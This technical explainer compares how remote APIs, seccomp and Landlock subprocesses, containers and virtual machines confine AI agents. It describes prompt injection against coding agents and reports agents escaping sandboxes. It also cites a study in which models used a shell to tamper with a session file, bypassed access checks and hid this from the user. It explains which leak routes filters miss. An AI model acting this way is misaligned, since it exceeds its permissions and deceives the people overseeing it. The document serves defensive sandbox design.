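# How strongly remote model APIs, filtered subprocesses, containers, virtual machines and language-level sandboxes isolate AI agents

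## What has to be isolated when an AI agent runs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. For example, a developer can describe a bug to a coding agent like Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the agent reads the project, changes it and reruns the tests until they pass. Along the way, the computer runs a lot of code that nobody has reviewed, some of it written by the model seconds earlier and some downloaded in packages from the internet.

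Isolation, or sandboxing, puts a boundary around such code to limit what it can read, change and contact. People who run agents can leave the model on a remote server and exchange only text with it, or they can run the code in a restricted process, a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox built into a programming language. Engineers call all of these "isolated", but shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out that they have different boundaries and fail in different ways.

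### Model, harness and code

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes the steps of that loop. A program assembles a list of messages from the user's request, saved notes and descriptions of the available tools. It sends the list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command, the program executes it, appends the result and calls the model again. The loop stops when the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit.

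An agent has three parts. The model is the trained network that turns input text into output text or structured requests. It does nothing else, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the loop. The third part is the code that tool calls start, such as a shell command, a test suite or a script the model has just written.

"Where does the agent run?" therefore has three answers, and Anthropic's products alone combine them in several ways:

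| Product | Model | Harness | Code from tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | Anthropic's servers | the laptop | the laptop |
| Claude Cowork, first version | Anthropic's servers | a virtual machine on the user's desktop | the same virtual machine |
| Claude Cowork, later version | Anthropic's servers | the desktop, outside the virtual machine | the virtual machine |
| Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers | the customer's own infrastructure |

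Anthropic moved the harness in Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, out of the virtual machine to stop startup failures from freezing the product, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. While the harness ran inside the virtual machine, it failed whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. One advantage of the older design was that no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

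Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a hosted service that lets customers choose between a sandbox in Anthropic's cloud and one of their own. The service originally ran everything in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this was insecure because code written by the model ran beside the access tokens, so an attacker could get the tokens just by persuading the model to read its own environment. The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar separation in AISI's testing framework, Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

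### One file read, from script to disk

Suppose the model requests a short Python script that prints a project's notes file. The harness starts the Python interpreter as a new process, which is a running program with its own memory. The processor translates every memory address the process uses through tables that the kernel maintains. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, processes and the network. Unless it has arranged sharing, one process's tables do not map to another's memory, so the script normally can't reach the harness's memory, which holds the conversation and perhaps an access key. This separation still needs some care, because operating systems offer debugging functions that let one process inspect another. If the harness runs the script inside its own process, the separation does not exist.

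The script cannot access the disk directly. To open the file, the interpreter makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Programs normally need system calls to affect anything outside their own memory. The interpreter puts the file's path in an agreed location and executes an instruction that switches the processor into a privileged mode and jumps into the kernel. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the file's permissions allow access by the account running the process and, if they do, returns a small number that stands for the open file. The interpreter then makes another system call to read the contents. The kernel takes them from a cache in memory or has a driver fetch them from the disk, copies them into the script's memory and lets the script continue. Network traffic also goes through the kernel, using different system calls. According to shayon.dev, Linux has roughly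 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of kernel code behind them.

The permission check in this story depends on the file and the account, not on the task. If the developer can read her private keys, so can any script that runs under her account, even when its task, such as fixing a test, doesn't require them. This is called ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has merely because of the account or process it runs in, without anyone granting them for the task. UT Austin's lecture *OS isolation* gives the example of a student's homework submission that runs under the grader's account, where it can read the grader's keys and post them to the web. The lecture applies the same threat model to an agent that runs an unfamiliar project's tests.

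An agent running in the cloud often inherits more access. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, lists credentials in environment variables (settings shared by all programs started from the same place), access to internal services, the right to run commands and write access to shared data. The agent can get all of this while the operating system works as designed, without any software flaw.

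The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. For a file read, this includes the processor, the kernel with its file-system code, and the permission settings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists four parts of the trusted base for agents: the operating system of the host (the machine the sandbox is meant to protect), the sandbox, the policy, and the component that permits or rejects each action. The model is outside the trusted base, and the paper's argument makes no assumptions about how it behaves.

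Whether to trust the harness, the code that drives the model, is less settled. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents' commands, treats both the harness and the kernel as trusted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) defines "the agent" as the model, the harness and every process they start, and treats all of it as untrusted. The stricter choice looks prudent for many existing harnesses. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file-access rules ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so the rules were no better protected than the code exposed to hostile input.

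### The threat model and a running example

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project is in one folder on her laptop. Her private key, a secret file that proves her identity to other computers, is outside that folder. The agent reads the project's files to find the bug, and one of them contains a planted instruction for coding agents to read the private key and send it to an outside address.

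The harness adds the file's contents to the message list like any other result. The model then receives the developer's request and the stranger's instruction in one stream of text, and nothing enforces the difference between them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it issues a tool call for a command that reads the key and sends it over the network. On an unprotected laptop, the kernel allows both steps because the developer's account has permission to read her key and use the network.

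*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven real attacks. In one, text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets and send them out through a command that required no human approval.

How often a model follows malicious instructions depends on the model, who wrote the instructions and how they arrived, so an operator can't rely on a single rate of resistance. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. The agent followed instructions planted in project files in nine of ten runs, and it accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten. This was a small experiment with one model, and newer models resist better. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the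 time after 100 adaptive attempts. But in an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a task that a colleague had doctored, and Claude read and sent off cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so nothing about it looked out of place.

The code can also do harm without a planted instruction. The model may make a mistake. For instance, it may wrongly conclude that a failed login caused the bug and search the developer's keys for one that works. Or it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face.

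The boundary has to hold whether an attacker, an error or an unwanted goal is behind the agent's actions, because the kernel receives the same system calls in each case and has no information about the cause. In *SideKernel*, which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) writes, "The reason the agent turns hostile is immaterial to the threat model", and assumes that the hostile party has full privileges inside the sandbox. Anthropic's list of causes also includes a careless or malicious user, but the kernel cannot distinguish this cause from the others either.

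Some engineers think this assumption is too strict for a laptop. According to shayon.dev, the local danger is an agent that is mostly helpful but occasionally confused, and permission rules enforced by the operating system are a reasonable guard against that, even if a determined attacker might get around them. Such rules can stop the attack in the running example, which doesn't need a flaw in the kernel. They protect less well if the planted text also brings a program that attacks the kernel. The milder assumption is hard to justify once strangers can write part of the model's input, so the comparison of hosting arrangements here uses the strict one.

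### Six isolation properties

What should a boundary guarantee against such code? The following is a working list for this comparison. No standard defines it.

- Memory separation: the agent's code cannot read or change the memory of the harness or other trusted programs.
- System-call confinement: the agent's code can make only the system calls on an allowed list.
- Kernel separation: a flaw in the kernel that serves the agent's code does not by itself give control of the host.
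- File and credential separation: the agent's code can reach only the files and secrets that someone has granted to it.
- Network confinement: the agent's code can send data only over routes that pass a check.
- Disposability: nothing the agent's code changed survives the end of the session unless someone deliberately keeps it.

In the running example, file and credential separation would stop the read, and network confinement would stop the transmission. Either is enough to keep the key from the attacker. System-call confinement helps less, because the theft uses the same calls as a normal test run, which also opens files and often network connections. Kernel separation protects against code that attacks the kernel, but this theft uses only permissions the code already has. Disposability limits slower damage, such as an altered configuration file that a later session relies on. *Externalization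 in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, describes Codex-style agents as running each task in its own cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, so that one run cannot contaminate the next.

Other sources classify isolation differently. AISI uses three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether it can escape to or compromise the machine) and network. The host axis covers several of the six properties. The tooling axis matches none of them, since the harness can withhold a tool before any code runs. Prasakis draws just two boundaries, one between the agent and the host and one between the agent and every other machine. In UT Austin's lecture, the operator lists what a job may read, write, connect to and consume, and everything else is forbidden.

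The list of six properties does not cover what a program can consume. A program that starts endless copies of itself can bring a machine to a halt without breaching any of the six, so Wang and Zheng give Sandlock limits on memory, processor share and the number of processes. They also treat kernel flaws as out of scope, so by their own account Sandlock does not aim to provide kernel separation.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is broader in scope and describes five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. The six properties mostly belong to the execution boundary. Much of the rest of the survey concerns which text a model should treat as an instruction, and a sandbox can only limit the damage when the model gets this wrong.

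The most exact statement comes from Ciliberto and colleagues. In their framework an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract, and a gatekeeper program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. That is worth little if the agent can act by some other route, so the guarantee for every agent rests on an assumption they label A7, "Isolation of the agent". It has three clauses:

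1. Apart from the calls the Airlock runs for it, nothing the agent does through any channel, including files, network connections, shared memory and messages to other processes, changes the outside world, the recorded state or a tool that is running.
2. A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call.
3. What happens during the call depends only on the current world and state, the tool's internal state and that input, and never on what the agent is computing meanwhile.

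From this they derive a lemma. Write E^α(i, s, s′) if a tool that starts on input i in state s can bring the system to state s′ while agent α is running, and E^•(i, s, s′) if it can do so with none of the agent's processes running. Under A7, for every agent α,

E^α(i, s, s′) ⟹ E^•(i, s, s′).

Anything that can happen to the world, the state and the tool while an agent runs could also happen without the agent. The proof goes through an execution step by step and deletes the agent's steps. Each deleted step left the world, the state and the tool unchanged, and every other step remains possible without it. Engineers can therefore study a tool once, with no agent present, and the result holds for any agent, including a malicious one.

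A7 overlaps only partly with the six properties. Its first clause covers interference through memory, files and the network, but it forbids only *changes*. In the running example, the agent could therefore read the private key without violating that clause, and would violate it only by sending the key out. File and credential separation is stricter because it blocks the read. A7 does not include kernel separation. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest meeting the assumption with a container or a lightweight virtual machine that cannot reach the files, memory or credentials that the Airlock holds. The container or virtual machine also has no network access, except for a connection to the model's provider where the contract permits one. The lemma assumes perfect isolation, so it applies equally to both, but they differ in how believable that assumption is.

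### The hosting strategies

Four of the strategies confine the code. In a filtered subprocess, the harness starts each command as a separate process and has the operating system block its access to certain files, connections and system calls. Linux does this partly through seccomp, which permanently restricts the system calls a process can make. A container gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine while they share its kernel, although some container systems add a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by processor hardware and a supervising program called a hypervisor. A language-level sandbox relies on an interpreter, compiler or language runtime to enforce the restrictions. One example is WebAssembly, a program format with no system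 calls of its own.

A remote API separates a different part of the agent, the model, which runs on the provider's servers. The harness sends it text and receives text or tool calls in return.

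## The case for calling the model over a remote API

Many agents use a remote model because the strongest models run only on their providers' servers. This also has a security benefit, since a remote model cannot act directly on the computer running the harness. But it does not protect that computer from the code that the harness runs at the model's request, which is the main danger for most agents.

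### One call, step by step

Suppose the developer's harness offers the model one tool, which fetches the log of the last test run. The harness sends the provider an access key, the message list and a description of the tool and its arguments over an encrypted connection. The provider's servers check the key, convert the messages into numbers, compute the model's reply piece by piece and send it back. Any tool call in the reply is a block of structured text with the tool's name and arguments, and a separate field shows that the model stopped to use a tool.

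The harness then fetches the log and returns it with the next request. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange, in which the developer's application runs the code.

Without the tool, the client only parses the reply and displays it as text. The reply arrives as bytes in the client's memory, and the client's code determines what happens to them. If the model writes a command that deletes every file on the disk, the client displays the command without running it. The laptop's kernel has created a process for the client but none for the model, so the model has no open files or memory on the laptop and can't make system calls there.

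For the model alone, this arrangement provides all six isolation properties:

- Memory separation: the model runs in the memory of another machine, and the two machines share none.
- System-call confinement: the model has no local process, so its list of possible system calls on the laptop is empty.
- Kernel separation: the provider's kernel serves the model. A flaw in that kernel could endanger the provider, but it would not by itself give anyone control of the laptop.
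- File and credential separation: the model receives only what the client puts in the messages.
- Network confinement: the client connects to the provider and to nobody else, whatever the reply contains.
- Disposability: the model changes nothing on the laptop. The client resends the conversation with every call, so it can end a session by deleting its own copy.

The trusted computing base on the laptop is also small, consisting mainly of the client's networking code, its parser and the code that displays the reply. This code has to work correctly, and the client must do nothing with the reply except parse and display it. A chat window that automatically loads links from a reply breaks this condition, because it makes network requests to addresses that the model wrote. Parsers can also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) records one, since fixed, in a tool-call parser in vLLM, a program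 for running models on one's own servers. The flaw could let model output run as code on the serving machine, which with a remote API would have been the provider's.

### Where the argument stops

A text-only client can't fix a failing test, so the developer gives the agent a shell. Almost nothing changes in the exchange with the provider. Anthropic publishes a standard description of a shell tool, and calls to it have the same format as calls to any other tool. As Anthropic explains, the developer's application still has to carry out the call. The harness does this by starting a process on the laptop, and this process has memory and can open files and make system calls.

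In the running example, the developer pastes the failing test and the project file that contains the planted instruction into the text-only client. If the model follows the instruction, it can only write out a command that would read the private key and send it away. If it produces a tool call for a shell that the client never offered, the client has no code to run the call. The key leaves the laptop only if the developer copies the command and runs it herself.

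With a shell, the same model on the same server produces the same command, but as a tool call that the harness executes. On an unprotected laptop, the theft then succeeds. The model still has all six properties, but the running command has at most one, which is that the kernel normally keeps its memory separate from the harness's.

A shell command that prints the key also leaks it to the provider, which receives each command's output with the next call. This happens even if a firewall blocks the attacker's address.

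Many harnesses fall between these two cases. Instead of a shell, they give the model narrow tools, such as one that looks up a customer's booking. The model chooses the arguments, and the developer's code carries out the call. This is much safer than a shell, but isolation then depends partly on how each tool is designed.

### An experiment with and without a shell

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested how well narrow tools confine an agent, using a hotel management system that their own organisation operates. The agent worked for a user who was allowed to see data from three hotels but was dealing with only one. The researchers counted a trial as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned a record from another hotel, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

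The study compared three versions of the tools. In version A, the agent supplied a hotel number, and the server checked that the user had access to that hotel. In version B, the agent did not supply a hotel number, and the server took the hotel from the session. Version C was the same as A, with an added instruction to the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data. Some requests were harmless. Others contained a plausible business reason for looking at a second hotel, a fake system command, or an instruction planted in a guest's note. There were 373 trials with eight model configurations.

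Under version A, agents given the plausible request tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26 attempts. The other 15 trials all used GPT-5.6 models, which declined. The leaks went through the tool itself, so removing the shell would not have prevented them. The server checked requests against the user's permissions, which were broader than the task needed.

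Under version B, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the plausible request, the agent got the data anyway by using its shell to tamper with the session's record of which hotel it was working for. The test kept that record in a file the agent could write to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one, and neither mentioned the tampering in its answer to the user. Both models run on remote servers, but that made no difference to what their shells could reach.

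Baig and colleagues first concluded that the shell was the cause, since the agents without one had not tampered with anything. However, those agents used the two smallest models in the study, from different companies, with only four trials each. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with Claude Opus 5. They kept the model, prompts, tools and data access the same and changed only what the agent could reach around the tools:

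| What the agent had | Trials, all versions | Leaks under version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel tools only | 45 | 0 of 15 |
| Hotel tools, a shell and file access | 45 | 0 of 15 |

There was no difference, and Baig and colleagues withdrew their first conclusion. They now hold that outside reach is necessary for this kind of tampering but not sufficient, since an agent that can write to the file may still leave it alone.

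This does not show that a shell is safe, because with no leaks in 15 trials the 95% confidence interval still runs up to 20%, and the comparison covers only one model. The behaviour of other models in the study also changed a lot between model versions. Under version A, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the fake system command in all 18 trials, while the GPT-5.6 models obeyed it in none of 15. An operator who switches models, or whose provider updates one, could get either result. The operator controls what the agent can reach, and Baig and colleagues recommend relying on that. In their production design, a cryptographic signature protects the record of which hotels a session may access, so an agent could not forge it with a shell alone.

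### Remote and local inference

An operator who doesn't want to send data to a provider can download an open-weight model and run it herself, normally with an inference server such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM. The server loads the model and answers requests from the harness over a local connection. The model still only returns text. A trained network is a large collection of numbers, and running it is arithmetic that makes no system calls of its own. But the inference server is ordinary software that loads files, parses requests and often stores conversations. Running it locally adds it to the laptop's trusted computing base.

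In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested whether local inference keeps prompts confidential, using four families of open-weight models and two consumer platforms. In 24 hours of automated testing, with more than 12 million runs, they found no crash in the code that loads model files and no malformed file that loaded successfully. But they recovered prompts from the server's memory after it had answered, and they found that desktop applications kept prompts on disk as plain text. In llama.cpp, a flaw in the permission checks let one client restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. They also counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet on 4 July 2026.

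Ibrahim and colleagues consider, among other attackers, an ordinary program running under the same account as the inference server. A command run by an agent's shell tool fits that description. On a laptop with local inference and no sandbox, a planted instruction might therefore expose old conversations as well as the private key. A remote API reduces but does not remove this risk, because the harness usually keeps its own record of the conversation on the laptop.

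The server may also be open to interference. According to vLLM's official guide, *Security*, an access key protects only some of the server's functions. Others need no key, including one that runs the model and, in some configurations, ones that pause it or replace its weights. Code that an agent runs on the same network could in principle use these functions to alter the model that directs the agent. *Security* recommends putting the server behind a proxy that lets through only chosen functions. It also warns that vLLM's optional demonstration tool for running Python uses a container with no network isolation by default, so code written by the model may be able to contact other services on the operator's network.

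A harness can also load the model into its own process, as a library. There is then no network connection or server to configure, but the model and the harness share memory. A flaw in the code that loads the model or parses its output therefore exposes everything in the harness's memory, such as access keys and the rules for approving commands.

| | Remote API | Inference server on the same machine | Model inside the harness process |
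|---|---|---|---|
| Shares memory with the harness | No | No | Yes |
| Shares a kernel with the harness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that opens the model file | The provider's server | The local server | The harness |
| Inference sends prompts off the machine | Yes | No | No |

Opening a model file can be enough to run an attacker's code. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can run other code as the file loads. Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats that hold only data in a fixed layout. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle models in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%, on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The repositories were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Publishers of the Pickle models included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM,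 so an operator can't avoid the format just by choosing well-known publishers.

Most of these files are probably harmless. Of the 8,859 for which Hugging Face had a scan result, it labelled 21 as unsafe and another 2,998 as needing caution. But Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Loaders that permit only approved operations are another defence, although one blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in an earlier evaluation.

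A client of a remote API never opens a model file, so the risk of malicious code in the file falls on the provider. For local inference, the simplest precaution is a data-only format. If the operator needs a Pickle file, she can load it in a sandboxed server that holds no credentials. A separate process under her own account gives little protection by itself, because code in the file could still read whatever she can read.

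### What remote inference costs

Remote inference sends the whole message list to the provider. For a coding agent, that includes the developer's request, the source files the agent has opened and the output of every command. Baig and colleagues treat this as a real transfer of data to a third party. In their earlier trials, they sent booking numbers, dates and hotel names to model providers. In the later trials with GPT-5.6, the server replaced the names and numbers with temporary aliases before the data reached the model. Other operators can do the same when the model doesn't need the real values, but a coding agent usually needs the real source code.

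The operator also has to trust the provider's replies. The harness can't distinguish the model's tool calls from those forged by somebody who has taken control of the provider's servers. A sandbox designed for a hostile model also helps against forged calls, but it can't protect text the harness has already sent.

Some tools run on the provider's side. With Anthropic's tools for web search, fetching pages and executing code, Anthropic's servers run the call and return the result to the model, sometimes several times, before the developer's application gets a response. The application usually receives details of what ran only afterwards, so it can't approve each step. However, none of this code runs on the developer's laptop.

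The provider must then protect its own systems and keep its customers' code and data apart. Anthropic runs code for its chat product, claude.ai, in containers with gVisor, a user-space kernel, and discards the files after each session. It considers the possible damage minimal but acknowledges that the design limits what Claude can do, because the code has no access to the user's files. The developer would have to upload the project to have her test fixed this way.

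### The harness inside or outside the sandbox

When the code from tool calls runs in a sandbox, the operator still has to decide where to put the harness. The simplest option is the same sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this as a common choice, and Anthropic started that way with Managed Agents. According to Anthropic, this let the harness edit files with direct system calls and spared the engineers from designing interfaces between services.

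OpenAI recommends separating the "harness" from "compute" in its Agents SDK, a library for building agents. The harness handles the agent's loop, calls to the model, approvals, logs and the record needed to resume after a failure. Compute is the sandbox, where commands run, files change and packages get installed. OpenAI considers running the harness inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes, but points out that this puts control of the agent within the same boundary as the code directed by the model. An agent that only has to give a short reply and needs no workspace doesn't need a sandbox.

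OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives three reasons for separating the harness from the sandbox. The separation helps keep credentials away from code the model has written. A run can continue if its sandbox is lost, because the harness can restore a saved copy of the workspace in a new container. One agent can also use several sandboxes, or none until it needs one.

Anthropic's experience with Managed Agents supports all three. When everything ran in one container, the session was lost if the container failed. To investigate a stuck session, engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data. Every session also had to wait for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, the median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by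 more than 90%.

Anthropic considered leaving credentials in the container and limiting what each could do. It rejected this as the main solution because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited credential, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, for many external services, a separate proxy now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so even the harness never receives it.

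Claude Cowork is a harder case because its harness runs on the user's computer. In the first version, Claude worked as an ordinary user inside the virtual machine, and the credentials stayed outside. Moving the harness out of the virtual machine therefore did not have the same benefit for credentials as in Managed Agents. It did improve reliability, since Claude can now help the user find the problem when the virtual machine fails to start. Anthropic also moved out local tool servers, which are programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when it was updated, and some needed to work with programs outside it. The virtual machine no longer confines these servers, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs.

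Anthropic's judgement that moving the harness reduced security only slightly is plausible for the code that Claude writes but less certain for the harness itself. A harness outside the sandbox reads text from strangers with the user's permissions, so a flaw in it can expose the host directly. Claude Code's harness also runs on the host, and between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of such flaws, which let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the project. The harness can also run a particular command without the sandbox, and a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval could cause it to do this.

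A harness inside the sandbox avoids these problems but has others. The code it starts may be able to read its credentials or change its records. The harness also needs a network route to the model's provider, and one report to Anthropic showed that this route can be used to take files out of the sandbox. If the operator has the resources, it is safer to keep the harness outside the code's sandbox and confine it separately. Running the harness on the provider's servers and the sandbox elsewhere protects the developer's laptop in this way, but requires trusting the provider with more of the system.

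A program's design can separate the harness from the code without isolating them from each other. OpenAI's SDK lets a developer keep the same agent and change only where its commands run. For quick local work, OpenAI suggests Unix-local, which creates a temporary workspace on the developer's machine. It recommends Docker for container isolation. Both options separate the harness from compute, but how well the developer's private key is protected depends on which one she picks.

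## The case for a subprocess restricted by the operating system

A developer who wants the agent to use her own compiler, packages and project folder can run each command as an ordinary process on her laptop and have the kernel block whatever the task doesn't need. Claude Code and Codex both offer this. On Linux, it requires combining several kernel features. Seccomp, the best known, restricts system calls but can't protect a particular file, so by itself it would not stop a command from reading the private key in the running example.

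### How seccomp filters system calls

Linux gives every process a large number of system calls, many of which most programs never use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that each unused call still exposes kernel code that may contain bugs. Seccomp lets a process give up the calls it doesn't need.

Strict mode, the simplest version of Linux's seccomp filter, allows a process only four system calls, which let it read and write files that are already open, exit, and return from a signal handler. That is enough for pure calculation, but a test suite couldn't start because loading a program requires a call that strict mode blocks.

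Agent sandboxes use filter mode instead. The process gives the kernel a small program in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which engineers first designed for sorting network packets. From then on, the kernel runs this filter on every system call the process makes, before carrying out the call. The filter receives a short read-only record:

- the number of the call (on a 64-bit PC, for example, 257 is `openat`, which opens a file)
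- the processor architecture whose calling convention the process used
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments, as raw numbers

It then returns one of eight verdicts. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives them in this order, strictest first:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the process without running the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
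| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error code chosen by the filter |
| Notify | Holds the call until a supervisor process decides |
| Trace | Hands the call to an attached debugger, or returns an error if there is none |
| Log | Records the call and runs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

To confine a command, a harness starts a child process. The child installs the filter on itself and then replaces itself with the command, while the harness stays unrestricted.

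The command can't undo this, because Linux has no operation for removing a filter once it is installed. A process may add more filters if the existing ones permit it, but the kernel runs all of them on each system call and applies the strictest result, so a new filter can't loosen the restrictions. Every process the command starts inherits the filters, and they stay in place when a process loads a different program. If a shell runs a script and the script runs a compiler, the compiler is under the same restrictions as the shell.

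A process can install a filter without administrator rights if it first sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents it and its descendants from gaining rights by starting a privileged program. Without this requirement, an attacker could use a filter to mislead a program that has more rights than the attacker.

### One allowed call and one refused call

Here is a short allowlist in pseudocode. A real one for Python would be much longer.

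```
for each system call:
    if the architecture is not x86-64:
        kill the process
    if the call is read, write, openat, close, mmap,
                   connect, execve or exit_group:
        allow
    if the call is socket and its first argument is 1 (local):
        allow
    otherwise:
        return the error "operation not permitted"
```

The filter checks the architecture first because the same system call number can refer to different calls under different calling conventions. The Linux kernel documentation describes omitting this check as the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

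Suppose the agent again runs a script that prints the project's notes file. To open the file, the Python interpreter makes system call 257, `openat`. The filter receives the call number, the architecture and the arguments, including the memory address of the path. The architecture matches and `openat` is on the list, so the filter returns "allow" and the kernel opens the file.

Next, the script tries to contact a server. It makes call 41 to create a socket, which is one end of a connection. The first argument is 2, the code for an internet connection. The filter permits only code 1, for connections between programs on the same machine, so this call reaches the last line. The kernel creates no socket, and Python reports a permission error. A "kill" verdict would have ended the script, but an error is more useful to an agent because the model receives the message and can try something else.

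The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists like this one over denylists, which block chosen calls and allow the rest, because somebody has to update a denylist whenever Linux gains a dangerous call. Sandlock uses a denylist anyway. According to mistralrs' *Code execution design*, so does the sandbox in mistral.rs, a program for running models on one's own machine. A likely reason is that compilers and package managers use a wide and changing range of calls, and one missing entry in an allowlist can break a build. But a denylist restricts system calls less tightly, since it lets through any call that its author didn't think of.

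### What a filter cannot check

The filter allowed the script to open a file without checking which file it was. The system call's argument is only the address of the path in the process's memory, and BPF filters can't read what is stored there. The filter may therefore be unable to distinguish a request for the notes file from one for the private key.

The kernel's developers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from reading file paths. If a filter could read a path, another thread of the same program could replace it after the filter approves it and before the kernel uses it. Earlier sandboxes that intercepted system calls often had this weakness. Seccomp avoids it by checking only the numbers that the process passes directly.

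A filter can't select connections by destination either, because a program also passes the destination as a memory address. The filter can refuse all internet sockets, but it can't permit one server and refuse another, or choose among local sockets. The allowlist above therefore permits too much, because one local socket may belong to the container system Docker, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host.

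A seccomp filter also doesn't change the kernel code behind the calls it allows. An allowed `openat` runs the same file-system code in the host's kernel as it would without the filter, and if that code has a flaw, the command can still reach it. Blocking other calls gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw, but it doesn't separate the command from the host's kernel.

For these reasons, the Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool that sandbox developers should combine with other protections.

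In the running example, seccomp alone protects the key poorly. The allowlist above permits opening files, so the planted command can read the key. The filter could block all opening of files for writing, since the access mode is a plain number, but it would have to block this for the project's files too, and the agent then couldn't fix the bug.

The command can't send the key directly to the attacker as long as the filter blocks internet sockets. But if the tests need to download a package, the developer has to allow them, and then the command can connect to any address. Even with the network blocked, the command can leak the key to the model's provider by printing it. It can also change a script that the developer's shell runs at startup, and that script will later run without a filter.

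### Rules for files and connections

Linux has a separate feature for controlling files. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes a part of the kernel that lets any process limit its own access to files and network ports, again without administrator rights. The process first lists the kinds of action it wants Landlock to control, such as reading, writing and executing. Landlock then refuses all of these except where a rule allows them. For the failing test, the rules might be:

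```
/usr                 allow read, execute
the project folder   allow read, write, create, delete, execute
anything else        refuse
```

When the script tries to open a file, the seccomp filter runs first and allows the call. The kernel then reads the path, finds the file and looks for a Landlock rule on the file's folder or any folder above it. A rule covers the project folder, so the kernel opens the notes file in it. No rule covers the private key, so the request fails, even though the developer's account can read the key. Changing the path at the last moment doesn't help an attacker, because Landlock checks the file the kernel has found.

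| | Seccomp | Landlock |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | Call number and raw arguments | The file or port that the call would affect |
| Can allow one file and refuse another | No | Yes |
| Can refuse a system call entirely | Yes | No |
| Kernel code within the command's reach | Less | Mostly unchanged |

Like seccomp filters, Landlock rules can't be removed once they are applied. Child processes inherit them, and a process can add up to 16 layers of rules, each of which can only reduce access. Landlock also lets a confined process use the kernel's debugging functions only on processes under the same or tighter restrictions, so the command can't use them to inspect an unconfined harness's memory.

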